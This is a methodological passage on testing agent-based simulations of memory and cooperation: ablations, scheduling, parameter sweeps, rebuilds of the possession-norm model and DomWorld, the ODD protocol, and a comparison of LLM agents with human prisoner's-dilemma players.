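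The version without memory is hard to interpret because its results depend on how agents treat partners they have no record of. In the village, they treat everyone as a stranger and share, so thieves prosper. If the rule were to refuse strangers, nobody would ever share, and we would learn nothing about memory from the collapse. A fairer comparison would use agents that share in 80% of their meetings, whoever the partner is. They would be as generous as the agents in the full model but unable to tell a thief from a neighbour.

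A test in which agents store records but don't use them matters when the records have other effects. Hižak and colleagues' agents lose some payoff for every entry they store, and Volkmer and Alsabah's agents satisfy a need by exchanging information. Deleting memory would also remove that loss from the first model and some of the conversations from the second.

Shuffling is the most informative of the five tests. An honest villager that has identified all ten thieves refuses 10 of its 49 possible partners, or about 20%. After shuffling, it still refuses about 20% of the time, but it refuses honest neighbours as often as thieves. If sharing survives, it depends on how often agents refuse rather than on whom they refuse. The program should shuffle only within each agent's own list, since some agents have had worse experiences than others. It should also reshuffle before each decision, because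 a single lasting shuffle would let agents keep treating each partner consistently, even though that treatment would no longer reflect the partner's past behaviour.

Removing mechanisms one at a time can miss a pair that can substitute for each other. In Hižak and colleagues' model, for example, gossip partly undoes forgetting. A modeller can switch the use of scores, fading and gossip on and off in every combination, which takes eight versions, or 400 runs at 50 random seeds per version. The modeller has to compare the distributions of results rather than individual runs, because a version that skips a step draws fewer random numbers, which changes all later events even when the seeds are the same.

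If memory seems to matter, another version of the simulation can test whether a fixed trait would produce the same result. In the EMO-model, a fixed liking based on rank produced only part of it. *Emotional Bookkeeping and High Partner Selectivity* reports that agents with similar ranks still groomed each other, but that bonds between particular partners formed only when liking was learned and agents were highly selective.

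### The order in which agents act

In the possession-norm model, agents fight over food, and norm followers respect its owners. Researchers have rebuilt the model at least three times, and the rebuilt versions differ in the order in which agents act, a detail that many papers barely mention.

In Castelfranchi and colleagues' published version, all 50 agents act at once, so if three neighbours attack the same eater, it loses 4 units of energy three times. Saam and Harrer (1999), in *Simulating Norms, Social Inequality, and Functional Change in Artificial Societies*, let agents act one after another, so once an attacker has taken the food, nobody else can attack the victim for it. Staller and Petta (2001), in *Introducing Emotions into the Computational Study of Social Norms*, kept simultaneous action. Hales drew an agent at random 50 times per step, so in any one step about 36% of agents do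 nothing and 26% act more than once.

The table gives the number of attacks per run when all agents follow the same strategy.

| Version | Order of action | Blind | Strategic | Norm followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi and colleagues | All at once | 9,235 | 4,634 | 3,018 |
| Saam and Harrer | One after another | 14,134 | 5,798 | 1,809 |
| Staller and Petta | All at once | 9,245 | 4,684 | 1,474 |
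| Hales | Random draws | 15,943 | 5,120 | 940 |

In all four versions, blind agents attacked most and norm followers least, and norm followers finished with the most energy. But their energy lead over strategic agents ranged from 8% in Hales's version to 28% in Staller and Petta's.

Scheduling probably explains why blind agents attacked so much more in the two versions without simultaneous action. It can't fully explain why norm followers' attacks fell from 3,018 to 940, because Staller and Petta kept simultaneous action and still counted only 1,474. Hales's norm followers also never attack anyone stronger than themselves, a restriction the earlier ones did not have. Hales writes that Staller and Petta gave up simultaneous action, but their paper says otherwise, so a reader who relied on Hales would overestimate the effect of scheduling. The figure of 3,018 comes from a rerun by the model's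 creators. Staller and Petta report that the numbers in the 1995 study were much lower and that they could not explain the difference.

The value of memory changed more than the ranking did. This is the final strength of norm followers that share the grid with an equal number of cheaters:

| Version | No memory | Own experience | Own experience and gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi and colleagues | 2,634 | 3,764 | 4,734 |
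| Hales | 2,800 | 2,870 | 3,880 |

Gossip added about 1,000 in both versions, but private memory added 1,130 in one and 70 in the other. The gain of 70 is tiny, though with 100 runs per setting it is too large to be chance. Hales's norm followers made 320 attacks per run without memory and 379 with it, so what they remembered seldom changed what they did. Hales did not investigate why. One possible reason is that they attack a known cheater only if it is no stronger than they are, and by the time they learn from experience who cheats, the cheaters are usually stronger.

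A modeller can check whether the result depends on the order in which agents act by running the main comparison under two schedules, for example simultaneous action and a random order redrawn at each step. The modeller should also report when the program updates records. If A robs B, and B tells C before C's turn, C can refuse to deal with A in the same step. If the program updates records only at the end of the step, A has one more chance to deal with C before C can refuse.

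### Does the norm reduce inequality?

Conte and Castelfranchi concluded that the possession norm makes agents more equal as well as less violent. Saam and Harrer tested this by adding inheritance. About every 100 steps, an agent and a neighbour pool their strength, die and leave it to two children.

When the children inherited equal shares, the standard deviation of strength was 77 among norm followers and 202 among blind agents. When one child inherited 90%, it was 11,392 among norm followers and 7,662 among blind agents. Average strength and the number of attacks hardly changed. Saam and Harrer concluded that the norm reduces inequality only in fairly egalitarian societies and increases it in most unequal ones.

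Their measure makes the reversal look larger than it is, because norm followers are also richer, with an average strength of 7,404 against 4,852 for blind agents. Under unequal inheritance, the spread divided by the average is nearly the same for both groups, at 1.54 for norm followers and 1.58 for blind agents. Under equal inheritance, it is 0.010 and 0.042. So the norm loses its equalising effect when inheritance is unequal, but it doesn't make agents less equal relative to what they own.

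### Sweeping a parameter

An ablation compares a mechanism at full strength with no mechanism, while a parameter sweep also tries the values in between. Staller and Petta varied the strength of the norm this way. Their agents weigh hunger against the norm. At a norm strength of 0 they never respect it, at 6,000 they respect it once their energy reaches 2,000, and at 8,000 they always respect it.

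| Norm strength | Attacks | Average energy | Inequality (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,308 | 4,020 | 1,722 |
| 2,000 | 9,199 | 4,059 | 1,680 |
| 4,000 | 8,431 | 4,290 | 1,571 |
| 6,000 | 5,070 | 5,018 | 1,467 |
| 7,000 | 3,289 | 5,408 | 1,413 |
| 8,000 | 1,482 | 5,955 | 418 |

Attacks fall gradually, but inequality barely changes until the last step. Staller and Petta explain that the gap between strong and weak agents opens early, while everyone still ignores the norm, and that the norm later protects both equally. Someone who ran only the two extremes might have guessed that a fairly strong norm produces fairly equal agents. The sweep also shows that the range between 7,000 and 8,000 deserves a closer look.

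Parameters to sweep in a model with memory include the retention factor, the size of each change in score, the tolerance threshold and the weight of gossip. Testing five values of each of these four takes 625 combinations, or 12,500 runs with 20 seeds per combination. Varying one parameter at a time takes only 17 combinations, but it misses cases where the effect of one parameter depends on the value of another, as the effect of the half-life depends on the time between meetings.

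### Starting values and learned values

A score at the end of a run reflects both what the modeller put in and what happened during it. The two are easily confused in DomWorld, Charlotte Hemelrijk's simulation of primate groups. The setup rebuilt in *Agent-based models as scientific methodology* (Bryson, Ando and Lehmann, 2011) starts four males with a dominance value of 16 and four females with 8. Fights change these values, so each is a kind of memory of past fights. When aggression is fierce, females come to outrank more and more males, which Hemelrijk offered as an explanation of female dominance.

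An agent's chance of winning is its own value divided by the sum of both values, so a female at 8 beats a male at 16 one time in three. An unexpected win changes the values more than an expected one. If the female wins, she gains two thirds of a fixed step, and if she loses, she gives up one third. Her average change is

1/3 × 2/3 − 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.

The same holds for any two values, apart from a minimum that stops them from reaching zero. Fights therefore scatter the values without favouring either sex, and the starting order gradually disappears. In a random order each female outranks two of the four males on average, so the total summed over all females rises from 0 towards 8 out of a possible 16. Bryson and colleagues conclude that the rise in female dominance is only a drift towards randomness. Fiercer aggression speeds up the drift, and the result depends on when the modeller stops the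 run. DomWorld could never make most females dominant in the long run.

Starting the females at 16 and the males at 8 would reveal the drift, because the females would then lose rank. For the village, a modeller can compare the full model with one version in which scores stay at their starting values and another in which they fade but never respond to events. If agents start friendly towards neighbours and hostile towards outsiders, these two versions show how much of the peace was there from the beginning and how much came from fading alone.

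### Describing the model

An outsider can't run any of these tests if the paper leaves out half of the rules. *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) presents the current version of ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details), a standard format for describing agent-based models. The protocol has seven elements, which a modeller could fill in as follows for agents with memory.

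| Element | What to state |
|---|---|
| Purpose and patterns | What the model is for and which real pattern it should reproduce |
| Entities, state variables and scales | Every record an agent holds, its range and the length of a time step |
| Process overview and scheduling | Who acts when, and when records fade and change |
| Design concepts | Which results emerge and which the rules impose |
| Initialization | Starting scores and how the program draws them |
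| Input data | Any outside data that the program reads during a run |
| Submodels | The formulas and numbers for updating, fading and gossip |

Grimm and colleagues find that modellers often describe the story they have in mind instead of the code. Their motto is "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does". When Bryson and colleagues rebuilt DomWorld, the results were particularly sensitive to how long agents wait between moves, a detail missing from Hemelrijk's flow diagrams. They suspect this is why some other modellers had trouble reproducing DomWorld.

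A full description of a model typically takes five or ten pages, so it often ends up in a supplement that few people read. It also can't show mistakes the author doesn't know about, so modellers should publish their code as well.

### Comparing the model with real behaviour

Even a well-described model whose results depend on memory may not reflect how people or animals behave. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compares language-model agents with people who played a networked prisoner's dilemma in a large experiment. The agents played on the same networks as the people, one a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, the other an uneven network of 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours. They saw their neighbours' choices and payoffs from the previous round, so they had a memory of one round. The prompt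 called the moves green and brown to make the model less likely to recognise the game.

Nine openly available models produced very different levels of cooperation. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose a version of Llama 4, which came closest to the human average on the grid. Because they picked the best of nine, the match on that average is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Still, cooperation among its agents fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people, and it was similar on both networks.

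The agents matched individual behaviour less well. On the grid, people cooperated 37% of the time and agents 29%, but cooperation rates varied more between people (standard deviation 17 points) than between agents (7 points). When the program rewired the network every round, the standard deviations were 21 points for people and 5 for agents.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also simulated players that all cooperated at random at the human average rate. They measured how far each population's distribution of individual cooperation rates was from the human distribution. The random players were closer to people than the language models were on the fixed uneven network (distances of 0.074 and 0.091) and on the rewired grid (0.125 and 0.136). The language models were closer on the rewired uneven network.

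The agents differed most from people in how they responded to their neighbours' choices. People's chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the share of neighbours that had just cooperated. For agents on the grid that had just cooperated themselves, the chance typically differed from the human one by about 40 percentage points. For those that had just defected, the trend was the reverse of the human one. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues made 20% of agents choose at random, because some people in the experiment may have done so, the 40-point difference shrank to about 26 points.

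In a model of memory, the most important thing to get right is how agents act on a remembered event. A simulation that gets the average right but this response wrong may mispredict the effect of a longer memory or a different payoff.

Bryson and colleagues require a model to match the data, and they also require everything its agents have or do to have a plausible counterpart in the real animal. DomWorld does well at matching the data. It reproduces the central position of dominant animals, a contrast between tolerant and despotic groups, and the special treatment of females in their fertile period. But it produces the last two through frequent upsets in rank, and adult macaques seldom change rank. In despotic species, subordinates hardly ever defeat their superiors, so researchers can't measure whether an upset affects rank as the model assumes. DomWorld also predicts that fertile females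 fight more, but in one tolerant species, the Tonkean macaque, they fight no more than usual and perhaps less.

Bryson and colleagues then fixed every agent's dominance value, so that fights left no trace. Dominant agents still ended up in the middle of the group, provided that winners moved towards the losers they displaced, so the pattern did not depend on memory of past fights. Evers and colleagues also found that different rules for movement and perception can produce a similar group layout. A match between a simulation and real animals shows only that the simulation's rules are enough to produce the pattern. To find out whether animals follow those rules, researchers need to test a prediction on which rival models disagree, such as how often subordinates win.

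### A checklist for judging a published model

- Does the paper include a version without memory, and does it say how agents behave in that version?
- Did the modellers shuffle records between partners? If not, general wariness could explain the result.
- Are there enough runs to show the spread between seeds, and do the averages include runs in which the population died out?
- Does the result hold when agents act in a different order?
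- How much of the final pattern would appear if agents never met, from starting scores and fading alone?
- Did the modellers try intermediate parameter values, and is the best value at the edge of the range they tested?
- Could someone rebuild the model from the description, and is the code public?
- Does the comparison with people or animals cover differences between individuals and their responses to events, as well as averages?
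- Did the modellers tune the model to the same data they compare it with?
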